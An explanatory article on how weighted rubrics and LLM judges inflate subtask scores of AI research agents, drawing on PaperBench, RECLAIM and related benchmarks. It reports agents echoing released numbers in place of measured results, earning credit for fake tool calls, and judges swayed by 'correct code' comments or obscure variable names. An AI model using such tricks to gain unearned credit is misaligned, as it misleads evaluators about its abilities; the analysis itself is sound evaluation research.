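# Partial-Credit Rubrics and LLM Judges as Sources of Inflated Subtask Scores for AI Research Agents

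## How research agents are scored, and what an inflated score is

A machine learning research agent is a large language model connected to a computer by a program called a scaffold. The scaffold lets the model run commands, edit files and start training jobs, and returns the output of each step so that the model can choose the next one. An agent can work this way for hours without human input. AI developers want to know how much of a researcher's job agents can do, partly because capable agents could speed up AI development. One common test is to give an agent a published paper and see whether it can reproduce the results.

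A research task can require many steps, such as reading a paper, installing software, finding the data, writing or repairing code, training a model, and measuring its performance. Agents often complete some of these steps and then stop. Benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them) differ in how much credit they give for partial work, so the same work can get zero under one set of rules and a respectable-looking score under another.

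### Two benchmarks

In OpenAI's *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), agents try to replicate 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The agent receives a paper and an addendum in which the paper's authors clarify unclear points. It must write all the code itself, without looking at the authors' code. In the main experiment, each agent had at most 12 hours and one graphics processor. The agent submits a folder of code, which must include a script that runs every experiment. After the agent stops, the benchmark's operators copy the folder to a clean machine and run the script there, which separates results the code produces from numbers the agent typed in.

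An ICML paper usually contains many results, so one number is rarely enough to tell whether a submission has replicated it. Starace and colleagues therefore wrote a rubric for each paper with one of its authors. A rubric is a list or tree of requirements, usually weighted, against which someone grades a submission. A requirement is the smallest item that gets its own grade, which in PaperBench is a pass or a fail. One requirement might be that code exists to generate a certain set of predictions, another that a certain experiment ran and recorded its scores, and another that removing one component lowers the average score as it did in the paper. The 20 rubrics hold 8,316 requirements, and agents never see them. The final figure, the weighted rubric score, is the weighted average of the grades on all requirements. The best model in that first experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0%.

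In early trials, experts needed tens of hours to grade one attempt at one paper by hand, so Starace and colleagues gave the job to an LLM judge, a large language model that grades submissions in place of a human. The judge grades one requirement at a time as a pass or a fail, using the paper and the files that look most relevant. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, grading a submission cost about $66, compared with $1,200 for an expert, which they based on an assumed 12 hours at $100 an hour.

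*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, September 2026) tests whether agents can reproduce one result from each of 100 papers from the 2025 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). Before any agent ran, the researchers chose the smallest experiment that still supports each paper's central claim and set its result as the target. For example, one paper introduces SharpZO, a method for adapting models that handle both images and text. Its target is 79.42% accuracy on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. An agent reproduces the paper if it gets that accuracy, within a tolerance, from an experiment it ran itself.

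RECLAIM's agents may use whatever was released with each paper. For 34 papers, that means code, data and trained model weights. For another 33, the weights are missing, so the agent has to train the model. For the remaining 33, there is no code, so the agent has to write its own. Agents get up to 96 hours per paper on an Nvidia H100, a processor common in AI work.

The judge here is also an LLM, Claude Sonnet 5. It reads each run's logs, transcript and saved outputs, treats the agent's own report as unverified, and traces each number back to the command that produced it. It scores the run from 0 to 10, and a score of 8 or more counts as "reproduced". To check the model's scores, three people divided up all 396 runs that started and scored each one once.

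The "reproduced" verdict comes close to an outcome check, which is a pass-or-fail test of the final result, such as whether a reproduced number falls within a stated tolerance. Marks below 8 allow partial credit. A sound run whose result lands just outside the tolerance can get a 7, one that clearly misses can get a 6, and a weak attempt gets a 4. Copying a number from the paper brings the mark down to 0. Salunkhe and colleagues publish the mean mark next to the share of papers reproduced, so readers can compare the two measures for the same runs.

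A subtask score covers one part of the research work, such as writing the code. PaperBench's cheaper version, Code-Dev, produces a subtask score, since the judge reads the code but nobody runs it. An end-to-end score, such as RECLAIM's share of papers reproduced, covers completing the whole task, from the starting materials to the final result. The gap is the difference between an agent's subtask score and its end-to-end score. A wide gap can suggest that agents can do the parts of research but can't yet combine them, but that interpretation is only as reliable as the subtask score.

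### Why graders give partial credit

Partial credit means points for some requirements when the agent has not completed the whole task. Without it, a benchmark can fail to distinguish better agents from worse ones. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes a benchmark called Into the Unknown, in which nine agents each wrote a follow-up to each of the same 15 recent papers in the computational and physical sciences. An LLM judge assessed the 135 submissions at three gates: research integrity, completeness, and the standard a scientist in the field would expect. A submission passes a gate only if it passes every item that counts there. Twenty-one submissions passed the integrity gate, but none passed all three, so all nine agents scored zero on the final verdict, and a much better model could also score zero.

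Starace and colleagues designed PaperBench to grade an agent's code and its execution as well as its results. They write that a rubric could include only results, since matching a paper's results replicates it by definition. They added the other requirements so that scores would rise in small steps as agents improve. Small requirements are also easier to grade. They divided the requirements until an expert who knew the paper could check any one of them in under 15 minutes, and they expect that more reliable judges will make such fine division less necessary.

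The strength of the argument from zeros depends on how hard the task is. In RECLAIM, the strict verdict still separates the agents. The best one reproduced 27 of the 100 papers, even though Salunkhe and colleagues left out all Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of the cost.

### What "inflated" can mean

An inflated score overstates what it is supposed to measure. This can happen in three ways, which people often confuse when they argue about rubrics. As a hypothetical example to distinguish them, suppose a paper claims that adding a new penalty term in training raises an image classifier's test accuracy from 71% to 75%. The rubric has ten equally weighted requirements. An agent submits a well-organized folder of code without having done a full training run.

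| Requirement | Careful expert | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| README with instructions for running the experiments | met | pass |
| Configuration file with the paper's settings | met | pass |
| Code that loads the data with the paper's train/test split | met | pass |
| Training loop for the ordinary classifier | met | pass |
| Penalty term that follows the paper's equation | not met | pass |
| Code that measures test accuracy | met | pass |
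| Full training run without the penalty | not met | fail |
| Full training run with the penalty | not met | fail |
| Accuracy of about 71% without the penalty | not met | fail |
| Accuracy of about 75% with the penalty | not met | fail |

The judge gives the agent 60%, but it has passed a penalty term that is implemented incorrectly. The function has the right name and takes the right inputs, but it divides by a quantity that does not appear in the paper's equation. This is a false pass, a requirement marked as met that a careful expert would mark as not met. Correcting it lowers the score to 50%.

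Real false passes look much like this one. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) lists several, including one where the judge passed a table row because it gave the market, study period and main conclusion, overlooking other fields that the requirement named. It also lists false fails, such as a judge failing an answer for lacking a phrase that wasn't required. False passes therefore raise a score only to the extent that false fails don't cancel them. Scores also depend on what the judge reads. In *AstaBench* (2025), a set of tests for scientific agents, the scorer reads the agent's paper, code and output files. For 16% of answers, the paper suggested that the agent had met a requirement but the code or output files showed that it had not, so a judge that read only the paper would have passed them.

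**The agent has met the requirement, but the requirement is too easy to count as progress.** The expert and the judge agree that the README and the configuration file are present. Neither file helps show whether the penalty works, and an agent could write both without understanding the paper. Removing these two requirements from the rubric lowers the corrected score from five out of ten to three out of eight, or 37.5%. Regrading by hand will not reveal this problem, because the grades are correct. Rates of agreement between judges and humans are therefore useful for assessing false passes, but almost useless for detecting easy requirements. Points from either false passes or easy requirements are unearned credit.

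*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) shows how much credit a scorer can give for form alone, on a task that produced a file of records rather than research. The test ran three prepared submissions through the benchmark's own scorer. An empty data file with tidy metadata and a neat run log scored 0.648 out of 1. A file of 2,345 invented rows in the right format scored 0.987, the same as the correct records. Measured against the true records, the empty file and the invented one both score zero. One of the scorer's six criteria was correctness, and the empty file still got 18 of that criterion's 30 points, so whether to blame the scorer or its criteria depends partly on how the terms are defined. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) avoids the question by measuring its "false-pass rate" against the true outcome of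 the task, so a judge that applies a lax rubric perfectly still produces false passes. Defining inflation more narrowly, one requirement at a time, is more useful for finding out what went wrong.

PaperBench includes no such demonstration. According to the paper, its requirements were written to avoid both wrong passes and wrong fails, but there are so many that loopholes cannot be ruled out.

**Readers can mistake a correct average for the share of the research completed.** Suppose the two easy items are removed and the judge makes no mistakes. The 37.5% is now correct, since the agent met three of eight requirements, but it doesn't mean that the agent did more than a third of the research. No model has finished training, the penalty has a bug in it, and there is no new evidence on whether accuracy goes from 71% to 75%. The average is the share of the rubric's weight that the agent earned.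 It would be the share of the research completed only if the weights reflected the effort involved or the value of what the agent found out. Starace and colleagues set PaperBench's weights by importance, not necessarily by difficulty.

*PRBench* (2026), a benchmark of 30 physics reproductions, provides a real example. OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.3-Codex scored 34% overall, with 78% for understanding the method, 92% for following instructions, 43% for code and 21% for the accuracy of the data it produced. Data accuracy carries 60% of the weight, yet the other three components contributed 21.4 of the 34 points. These figures could all be correct even though the end-to-end success rate was 0.0.

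Each fault needs a different fix. A better judge removes false passes, but correcting easy requirements takes a better rubric. If readers misread the average, reporting a second number beside it may be enough. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), a benchmark of reproductions across scientific disciplines, reports task completion next to its partial score.

In the invented case, the first six requirements can be treated as the subtask of writing the code. The judge gives that subtask 100%, while the whole task scores 0 on an outcome check, so the gap is 100 points. An expert would give the code five out of six (83%), or three out of four (75%) without the two easy items. Unearned credit explains 25 points of the gap. The other 75 arise because the agent wrote most of the code but did not finish the task.

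### The case for partial credit as a measure of skill

The outcome check may be the worse measure, because it gives a zero to both the invented agent and an agent that hands in an empty folder, even though their abilities differ. A researcher who took over the invented agent's tidy folder could correct one function, start the training runs and possibly have the paper's result within days.

Evidence from both benchmarks supports this view. Salunkhe and colleagues found that their agents differ more in how far they get than in how often they finish, so a count of finished papers hides much of the difference between them. Starace and colleagues recruited people with a doctorate in machine learning, or studying for one, to attempt some of the PaperBench papers. On three papers, the best of three attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, but only 8.9% on the requirements about matching the paper's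 results. A benchmark that credited only final results would rate these people as near failures, which seems wrong.

Outcome checks are noisy too. A faithful run can land outside the tolerance because of the random seed or the hardware. Salunkhe and colleagues could not tell such misses from mistakes by the agent, because they had no human reproductions from their own machines to compare with. Partial credit spreads the judgement over more observations. Starace and colleagues use this point to defend PaperBench, which has only 20 papers but tests agents on thousands of requirements. Their defence is weakened because requirements within a paper fail together. For example, a submission without its script gets zero on every requirement about execution or results, so the benchmark's 8,316 grades amount to far fewer independent ones.

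The disagreement is about whether early points predict finishing. If agents that do well on the code requirements go on to reproduce results when given more time, the partial score was measuring part of the real skill. If they stall, it was measuring something closer to the ability to write a plausible repository. PaperBench includes a small test of this, in which OpenAI's o1 model ran for 36 hours on four papers. It was ahead of the human experts at first, but its score mostly stopped rising after the first hour, and the humans, who started slowly, were ahead after a day. The early lead was a poor predictor of who would get further, though this was one model from early 2025 on a few papers, and newer agents may well behave differently.

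## What a weighted rubric score adds up

In PaperBench, the value of an early lead depends on how many points the rubric gives for early work. The rubric writers decide this when they choose the weights, before any agent starts.

### PaperBench's arithmetic

Each PaperBench rubric is a tree. The root is a single statement that the submission reproduces the paper. Below it are the broad outcomes this requires, perhaps one for each of the paper's main contributions, and each of those divides into narrower ones. The leaves are the requirements that the judge grades. For example, one of the 20 papers introduces functional reward encodings, a way of preparing a reinforcement-learning agent for new tasks. One branch of its rubric covers implementing the paper's methods. Several levels down is a leaf that requires the code to rescale each reward to between 0 and 1, multiply it by 32 and round down,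 which takes perhaps two lines.

A pass on a leaf counts as 1 and a fail as 0. Starace and colleagues set each node's weight by hand, relative to the other nodes under the same parent. A parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores, which is the sum of each child's score times its weight, divided by the sum of the weights. Repeating this level by level up the tree gives the root's score, which is the score for the paper. The headline score is the plain average over the 20 papers.

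In a small made-up rubric, the root has three children, for code, execution and results, with weights of 3, 2 and 1. The leaves within each branch have equal weights. An agent meets four of the five code requirements and nothing else.

| Branch | Weight | Leaves | Leaves met | Branch score | Points added to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 3 | 5 | 4 | 80% | 40 |
| Execution | 2 | 20 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
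| Results | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Whole rubric | 6 | 27 | 4 | | 40 |

The agent scores 40% without reproducing a result. An agent that met every code and execution requirement but reproduced no result would score 83%, because the results branch carries only a sixth of the weight.

The agent has met only 4 of the 27 requirements, or 15%, but its score is higher because the leaves are worth different amounts. A leaf's worth is the product of the shares along the path from the root. A code leaf is worth 3/6 × 1/5, or 10 points, and an execution leaf is worth 2/6 × 1/20, or 1.7 points. If the rubric's author divided execution into 200 leaves instead of 20, each leaf would be worth a tenth as much and the branch would still make up a third of the score.

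A flat list lacks this protection. On AstaBench's hardest research tasks, each rubric has 8 to 17 required yes/no items with equal weight, and the score is the share the agent meets (Li, Yang et al., 2026, *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard*). If the rubric's author split one item into three, that part of the work would count three times as much as any other item.

PaperBench's real rubrics have far more leaves about code and execution than about results. The published figures for the 20 papers add up to 3,674 leaves about code, 4,076 about execution and 566 about results, so only 7% of the 8,316 requirements concern whether a result matches the paper's. The mix also varies by paper. One paper studies why physics-informed neural networks (PINNs), which learn to solve differential equations, are hard to train. Its rubric has 1,963 leaves, of which 1,815 are about execution. The rubric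 for *What Will My Model Forget?*, which is about predicting which examples a language model will start to get wrong after an update, has 921 leaves, of which 872 are about code.

Each paper counts for 5% of PaperBench's headline score, however many leaves its rubric has. The PINN rubric holds nearly a quarter of all the leaves, while the smallest rubric has 69, so the average leaf in the smallest rubric is worth 28 times as much as the average leaf in the PINN rubric. Many of PaperBench's requirements therefore barely affect the score, which is another reason not to treat them as a substitute for more papers.

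The weights can only be estimated from the scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's total score of 21.0% combines 35.4% on code requirements with under 2% on each of the other types. If the scores by type use the same weights as the total, code requirements have nearly 60% of the weight but make up 44% of the leaves.

### Averages, all-or-nothing rules, gates and mixtures

*The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components* (Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger, 2015) sets out the standard terms for the same choices in exam scoring. Compensatory scoring adds or averages the marks for the parts of an exam, so a good mark in one part can make up for a bad mark in another. Conjunctive scoring requires candidates to pass every part. PaperBench's weighted average is compensatory, since points for code can make up for missing results.

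The two approaches can give very different results for the same people. In *Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment of operative competence*, 13 trainee surgeons took an exam with eight stations, including hernia repair and removal of the appendix. Nine passed on their overall mark, and nine passed under a rule that also required a pass in at least half the stations, but only one passed all eight. More than one of the 13 could probably operate, but an overall mark doesn't show whether a trainee can repair a hernia. A participant in *Investigating assessment standards and fixed passing marks in dental undergraduate finals* similarly worried that strength in one component could offset weakness in another and lead examiners to pass the wrong people.

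Requiring a pass in every part makes the final decision depend on the least reliable part. Möltner and colleagues studied 147 medical students at Heidelberg who had to pass two written exams and a practical one. Each exam was fairly reliable, with a coefficient above 0.75. But when they estimated how well the combined decision identified the students who truly met the standard, Cohen's kappa was only 0.49, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The figure is low partly because only seven students failed, which makes it hard to do much better than chance, so it may not carry over to other exams. The problem still applies to research agents, and it gets worse as the number of requirements grows. Under an all-or-nothing rule, a submission on the PINN paper would need 1,963 passes, and one mistaken fail would give a perfect replication a score of zero.

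RECLAIM avoids this problem by asking for one result instead of a list. Salunkhe and colleagues let the agent reach that result by any faithful route, and a new method earns as much credit as the original paper's. A rubric that lists the original paper's steps can penalise an agent for using a different method.

A gate is a compromise between an average and an all-or-nothing rule, in which some requirements must be met before others can earn any credit. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark for agents that search the web, marks certain nodes in its rubric trees as critical. If a critical node fails, its parent gets zero. If all the critical nodes pass, the parent gets the average of its non-critical children. The critical nodes are left out of that average because they usually represent basic constraints, such as staying within a budget, rather than progress.

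A gate's effect depends on where it sits in the rubric. In the made-up rubric, a gate at the root requiring the main script to run would cut the agent's score from 40% to zero. PaperBench's rule about missing scripts is a gate lower down that doesn't affect the points for code, so the agent in the example would still score 40%.

Gates can also be too harsh. *PPT-Eval* (2026), which tests agents on editing PowerPoint slides, describes an agent that added a required circle to a diagram but put it in the wrong place. Mind2Web 2's rule would give this attempt zero, so *PPT-Eval* uses a softer formula in which critical items still matter most, but failing one does not cancel the credit for everything else. In research, a gate on the result would give no credit to a sound run whose result fell just outside the tolerance.

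The fourth option is to mix an average with an all-or-nothing rule. *TheAgentCompany* (2024) tests agents on 175 office tasks in a simulated software company, and each task has several checkpoints worth points. The score for a task is:

score = 0.5 × (points earned ÷ points available) + 0.5 × (1 if the agent passed every checkpoint, otherwise 0)

An unfinished task can score at most 50%. An agent that earns nine of ten points gets 45%, and one that earns all ten gets 100%.

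The formula can be used to compare three ways of scoring the same runs. The best agent, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, finished 30.3% of the tasks and scored 39.3%. Solving for the missing term shows that it earned a plain average of 48.3% of the points per task, and about 26% on the tasks it did not finish. Simple programs checked the points in most cases, so an LLM judge's mistakes explain little of the 18-point gap between the completion rate and the plain average.

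Another kind of mixture is a geometric mean, which multiplies the part scores and takes a root. *DISCERN* (2026) uses one to combine scores for the three stages of scientific work it tests within each research track. An agent that scores 90%, 90% and 30% on the stages has an ordinary average of 70% and a geometric mean of 62%, and a zero on any stage makes the whole score zero. A geometric mean can still hide weak stages. *DISCERN*'s overall scores range from 39.8 to 78.1, but the range is 30.6 to 70.1 when only the weakest stage in each track counts. *DISCERN* also tests the stages separately, so none of these figures is the probability that an agent would get through all three in a row.

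Each of these rules also needs a way to handle requirements that the judge cannot decide. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026), which grades logs of agents' work against a checklist, leaves undecided items out of the score. If a log meets six items, fails two and leaves four undecided, it scores 75%, whereas counting the undecided items as failures would give 50%. The method also reports whether the judge marked any item as failed, because a high average can hide one fatal mistake. It separately reports how much of the checklist had enough evidence to judge, because a log can have no failed items while most are undecided.

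### Why averages and completion rates come apart

An agent's average rubric score can be far above its completion rate even when every grade is correct and every requirement is necessary. Suppose a task has 20 necessary requirements, and an agent meets 90% of them on average over many attempts. How often it meets all 20 depends on how the failures are spread across attempts.

| How the failures fall | Average score | Attempts with all 20 steps met |
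|---|---|---|
| All 20 steps succeed or fail together | 90% | 90% |
| Each step fails 10% of the time, independently | 90% | 12% |
| Every attempt misses exactly two steps | 90% | 0% |
| Each step needs the one before it, and succeeds 90% of the time once reached | 40% | 12% |

Suppose a task has 20 steps and an agent meets each one 90% of the time. The average score is 90% whether or not the failures happen together, because it depends only on the success rate of each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of meeting all of them is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If one cause, such as a broken installation, decides every step, then each attempt succeeds or fails completely, and the completion rate is also 90%. The completion rate can never be higher than the success rate on the hardest step, and in this example it can be as low as zero.

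The last row of the table describes a strict chain, in which an agent that fails at step five cannot attempt step six. The average also falls, because an agent loses all the later points when it fails a step, and the difference between the two measures shrinks from 78 percentage points to 28. PaperBench's rubrics are far from a strict chain, because an agent can write the code for an experiment without having run any of the earlier ones.

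Real agents show a pattern similar to the second row. The tasks in AstaBench's research benchmark have around ten steps, and the best agents complete up to about 70% of them on average. *AstaBench* notes that 0.7 to the tenth power is about 3%, and the highest rate of full completion it measured was 5%. Later agents have better averages, but the gap between average score and full completion remains. Li and colleagues report that their own system, Qiushi Engine, scored 81.6% across 40 of the hard tasks and met 416 of 507 requirements, but met every requirement on only four tasks, or 10%. With an average of 12.7 requirements per task and an 82% success rate on each, about 8% of tasks would meet every requirement if failures were independent. With only four successes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 24%, so the result can't show how closely the independence assumption holds.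 Because these are the developers' own results and an LLM judge graded the work, the 81.6% may include false passes, but the 72-point gap could occur without any.

Li and colleagues also describe cascading failures. An agent that cannot load a required model may lose the points for that model's metrics, the statistical comparison, and the tests that remove one component at a time. Cascades lower the average score, but at any given average they raise the completion rate, because they concentrate the failures in fewer attempts. So a low completion rate next to a high average suggests that failures are scattered across attempts, or that nearly every attempt fails at the same point.

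Those two explanations lead to very different forecasts of what agents will be able to do. In the third row, the two missed steps could differ each time, which would suggest a generally capable agent that makes occasional slips, and a second attempt or a checking step might fix many of them. Or they could be the same two each time, such as getting a long training run to work and matching the paper's number, in which case the agent lacks a particular ability and retrying won't help. The average and the completion rate are identical in both cases, so a reader needs the scores for individual requirements, or at least for each type of requirement, to tell them apart.

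### Two submissions that both score 50%

Suppose a paper has ten equally important experiments, and each has requirements for code, execution and results with weights of 3, 2 and 1. One agent completes five of the experiments, with results that match the paper's, and does not start the other five. A second agent writes all the code for the ten experiments but runs none of it. The weighted average gives both agents 50%.

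| Way of adding up | Five experiments finished | All the code, no results |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 50% | 50% |
| All-or-nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Gate: an experiment earns points only if its result matches | 50% | 0% |
| TheAgentCompany's rule, applied to the whole paper | 25% | 25% |
| Geometric mean of the code, execution and results scores | 50% | 0% |

Only the gate and the geometric mean give the two agents different scores. TheAgentCompany's rule halves both scores because neither agent finished the paper. The rule adds a bonus for finishing, but it ranks unfinished attempts in the same order as the average does.

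Most people would probably say that the first agent has done more, since it has completed five experiments and produced evidence about the paper's claims. But there is a reasonable argument for the second, because Starace and colleagues note that if all the code were correct, running it would produce the paper's results. On that view, the second agent has almost replicated the entire paper and needs only computing time, while the first still has five experiments to write. However, they also consider it infeasible to establish that code is fully correct without running it. The second submission might therefore be worth nearly everything or almost nothing, depending on undiscovered bugs, and a score of 50% would be wrong in either case.

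A benchmark could address this by making credit for code depend on the results of running it, but PaperBench's rubrics do not contain enough information to do that automatically. Starace and colleagues explain that the order of the nodes under each parent implies that later nodes depend on earlier ones. For example, requirements about matching results come after requirements about implementing the method. But the rubrics do not specify which earlier requirements a given result needs, and Starace and colleagues suggest that future rubrics could include a dependency graph.

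Without such a graph, anyone recalculating PaperBench scores with gates would first have to decide which of the thousands of leaves belong together. The judge does not connect them either. It is given some of the preceding requirements as context, but it can fail the code for an experiment and still pass the result.

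## Credit for code that exists and credit for code that works

PaperBench's judge can reach these conflicting verdicts because it reads different files to grade code than to grade results. PaperBench divides the leaf requirements of each rubric into three types. For a Code Development requirement, the judge checks whether the source code appears to contain a correct implementation of something, such as a loss function. For an Execution requirement, it checks whether a particular step happened when the benchmark's operators ran the submission's script on a clean machine. For a Result Match requirement, it checks whether that run produced evidence of a particular result from the paper.

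| Files given to the judge | Code Development | Execution | Result Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| READMEs and other documents | yes | yes | yes |
| Source code | yes | yes | no |
| Script that runs everything | yes | yes | yes |
| Log of the clean run | no | yes | yes |
| Files the clean run created or changed | no | no | yes |

For every leaf, the judge also gets the paper, the full rubric and the requirement itself. Many submissions are too long for the judge to read at once, so it ranks the files by relevance and reads only the top ten. If a file outside the top ten sets the weight of a loss term to zero, the judge will miss it.

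The judge grades Code Development without any evidence from running the code. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that it is "in practice infeasible to fully determine the correctness of code without running it", so they grade execution and results separately. Code-Dev, the cheaper version of the benchmark, drops both, so an agent could score well on it with a program that crashes on startup.

A log is better evidence, but only about the steps that ran. The operators allowed each script up to 12 hours, but the average script finished in 5.5 minutes. Few experiments in a conference paper take so little time, so most logs probably covered a small part of the rubric requirements.

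For Result Match, the judge can look at the files from the clean run but not at the source code, so it can't trace a number back to the calculation behind it. If a program prints the paper's 75% accuracy next to its own figure, the judge has to work out from the script, the log and the documents which number the program measured. In RECLAIM, the auditor can trace a number back to a command, and Salunkhe and colleagues labelled nine of 400 runs as having echoed a number that came with the authors' release.

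### Four submissions for one requirement

The invented image classifier from earlier can show how far these kinds of evidence differ. Suppose its penalty is the squared difference between the model's output *a* on an image and its output *b* on a slightly distorted copy. The training loss is then:

loss = classification error + λ × ‖a − b‖²

Here λ is a positive constant. Four agents submit code, which must implement the penalty as in the paper's equation.

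- **Stub:** a function has the right name and a docstring (a comment that describes the function) with the correct equation, but it always returns zero.
- **Sign error:** the implementation is complete, but the code subtracts the penalty instead of adding it.
- **Unused function:** the function is correct, but the training loop never calls it.
- **Unusual code:** the code computes ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2a·b, which is the same quantity, with one-letter variable names and no comments.

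| Submission | Reading the code | Running the code | Checking the accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stub | Fail, unless the reader relies on the name and docstring | Finishes | About 71%, so fail |
| Sign error | Fail, if the reader notices one character | Finishes | Probably below 71%, so fail |
| Unused function | Pass for the function, fail for anyone who traces the calls | Finishes | About 71%, so fail |
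| Unusual code | Pass, if the reader does the algebra | Finishes | About 75%, so pass |

All four programs finish without an error, so a clean run is almost no evidence that this requirement is met. A log of the penalty's value during training would be much more informative. The value would stay at zero for the stub, would not be recorded for the unused function, and would tend to rise with the sign error. How informative an Execution requirement is therefore depends on which quantity its author asks the agent to record.

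Checking the accuracy is the only test that separates the correct code from the three faulty versions. But it fails all three alike, although one is a single character away from working. It also works only if the penalty has a large effect. If the paper had claimed a gain of 0.3 points and the tolerance were one point, the stub would pass.

The unused function is hard to grade even with full information. If the requirement only asks for an implementation, a pass is correct, but the requirement is too easy. If the requirement asks for a model trained with the penalty, giving credit is a false pass.

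In RECLAIM, the most common process failure was rebuilding a method without checking the code against any number in the paper. This happened in 63 of the 400 runs, including 38 of the 132 runs on papers with no released code. When agents succeeded in rebuilding a method, they checked the rebuilt part against a figure in the paper before spending much computing time on it.

Reduced-scale tests were weak evidence that a run would reproduce the paper's result. Salunkhe and colleagues found such tests in 45 of the 73 successful runs and in 148 of the 299 failed runs that they labelled. So 23% of the runs with a test reproduced the result, compared with 16% of those without one.

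### How names and comments affect LLM judges

A judge that only reads code may be misled by labels. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, using programs people submitted to beginner programming contests. They took 200 problems in each of five languages and chose one correct program and one that gave wrong answers for each problem. They removed all comments, then added one superficial cue at a time without changing what the program does. Six models saw only the task description and the code, and reasoned step by step before judging whether each program was correct.

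The table gives the results for GPT-4o on the Python programs. Half of the programs are correct, so an accurate judge would pass 50% of them.

| Cue added to the code | Correct programs passed | Wrong programs passed | All programs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% | 61% |
| Comment stating "correct code" | 92.2% | 49.0% | 71% |
| Comment implying an expert wrote it | 84.6% | 39.2% | 62% |
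| Variable names replaced with random letters | 87.3% | 44.6% | 66% |
| Comment implying a beginner wrote it | 79.6% | 29.0% | 54% |
| Unused function from another problem | 77.7% | 32.8% | 55% |
| Comments describing the wrong task | 60.5% | 17.5% | 39% |

Even without any added cues, GPT-4o passed more than a third of the wrong programs. Adding a two-word comment raised its overall pass rate by ten percentage points.

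The same comment had a larger effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, raising the share of Python programs it passed from 42% to 59%. Its accuracy rose only from 72% to 74%, because the comment led it to pass more correct programs as well as more wrong ones. Benchmark developers who checked only their judge's accuracy would not notice this bias, although the scores would have risen by 17 points.

Comments that described the wrong task had the largest effect on GPT-4o, which went from rejecting 15% of the correct Python programs to rejecting 40%. Agents often rewrite their code several times, so an outdated comment could plausibly lower an honest submission's score.

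GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed more wrong programs when the variable names were random, and Moon and colleagues found that the effect grew as the names got longer. One possible explanation is that a judge has more trouble spotting a bug in code it can't easily follow, and passes the code by default. If so, unreadable code might gain points from such a judge. The experiment therefore gives little support to the worry that judges will fail the unusual code in the example for its bare variable names.

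The other cues were weaker or less consistent. Comments that claim authority changed these three models' accuracy by at most 4.5 points in C++, Python, Java and JavaScript, although Moon and colleagues describe the typical effect of such comments as a strong positive bias. An unused function made GPT-4o stricter and Gemini more lenient with Python programs. Those functions solved unrelated problems, so the experiment doesn't show how a judge treats an unused function that implements the requirement. The judges remained biased when Moon and colleagues prompted them to write test cases before scoring.

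These results may not carry over to PaperBench. The judges were models from 2024 and early 2025, and they decided whether a short program was correct as a whole, while PaperBench's judge checks one narrow requirement with access to the paper. Narrow questions could reduce the bias because there is less to check, but long submissions could increase it because a judge reading thousands of lines may rely more on comments.

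Later work suggests that the problem extends to other models and to cues other than code comments. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) left the code unchanged and put the cues in the judge's prompt. Their judges compared a good and a bad candidate for code generation, code repair and test writing. Accuracy rose when the cues favoured the good candidate and fell when they favoured the bad one. Their GPT-based judge's accuracy changed most in test writing, where a distracting addition to the prompt cut it from 77.46% to 62.51%. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) finds that variable names influence how models interpret code even when renaming leaves the program's behaviour unchanged.

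Length matters in at least one other kind of judging. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) finds that models rating how relevant a passage is to a search query tend to rate short passages lower even when the meaning is the same, but that switching passages between active and passive voice makes almost no difference.

*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) is a way to test a particular judge before using it. It reformats, paraphrases, shortens or lengthens an answer, which should not change the grade, and it reverses an answer's meaning, which should. Both tests are necessary because a judge that passed every answer would look perfectly stable under reformatting.

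### When the judge has the evidence and still gives credit

A judge given logs and output files may not use them. *OmniStepBench* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) tested 42 models on 233 agent tasks, such as answering questions about images, analysing tables and working in a terminal. An LLM judge scored 4,096 of the 9,218 runs, alone or with automatic checks. The judge received the task, a rubric, the agent's final files and a summary of what the agent did.

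Liu and colleagues then searched these runs for positive scores with little sign of work behind them, using simple rules based on whether the agent had used a tool or written a file and how much text it had produced. The rules flagged 182 runs. A second LLM judge, from a different developer, reviewed the full record of each and found that the evidence did not support the score in 143. Liu and colleagues set those scores to zero.

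| Pattern | What happened | Local models | Hosted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlock loop | The agent repeated itself until it ran out of room, and still got points | 86 | 0 |
| Rubric leakage | The judge mistook the reference answer in the rubric for the agent's answer | 12 | 14 |
| Pseudo-tool-call credulity | The agent wrote text that looked like a command but never ran one | 20 | 0 |
| Output instability | The output was incomplete or malformed | 5 | 2 |
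| Timeout with credit | The agent ran out of time and still got points | 1 | 3 |

In one case of rubric leakage, an agent asked to find unusual values in a table of places replied that there were none, but the judge credited it with finding two values from the reference answer. In a pseudo-tool-call case, the agent had to identify an illness and write the answer to a file. It gave the right answer inside text that resembled a write command, but no file existed, and the judge gave full marks. Whether that agent deserved zero is debatable, since it knew the answer and failed only to write it to the file.

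The errors were much more common among the weaker models. By Liu and colleagues' task counts, the 12 models they ran on their own machine account for 1,241 of the judged runs, and the 30 hosted models for 2,855. The confirmed error rate is therefore 10% for local models and 0.7% for hosted ones. The local models had a short context (the amount of text a model can handle at once), which may explain many of the loops. An error like this would narrow the measured gap between weak and strong agents, because the weak ones receive more of the undeserved points.

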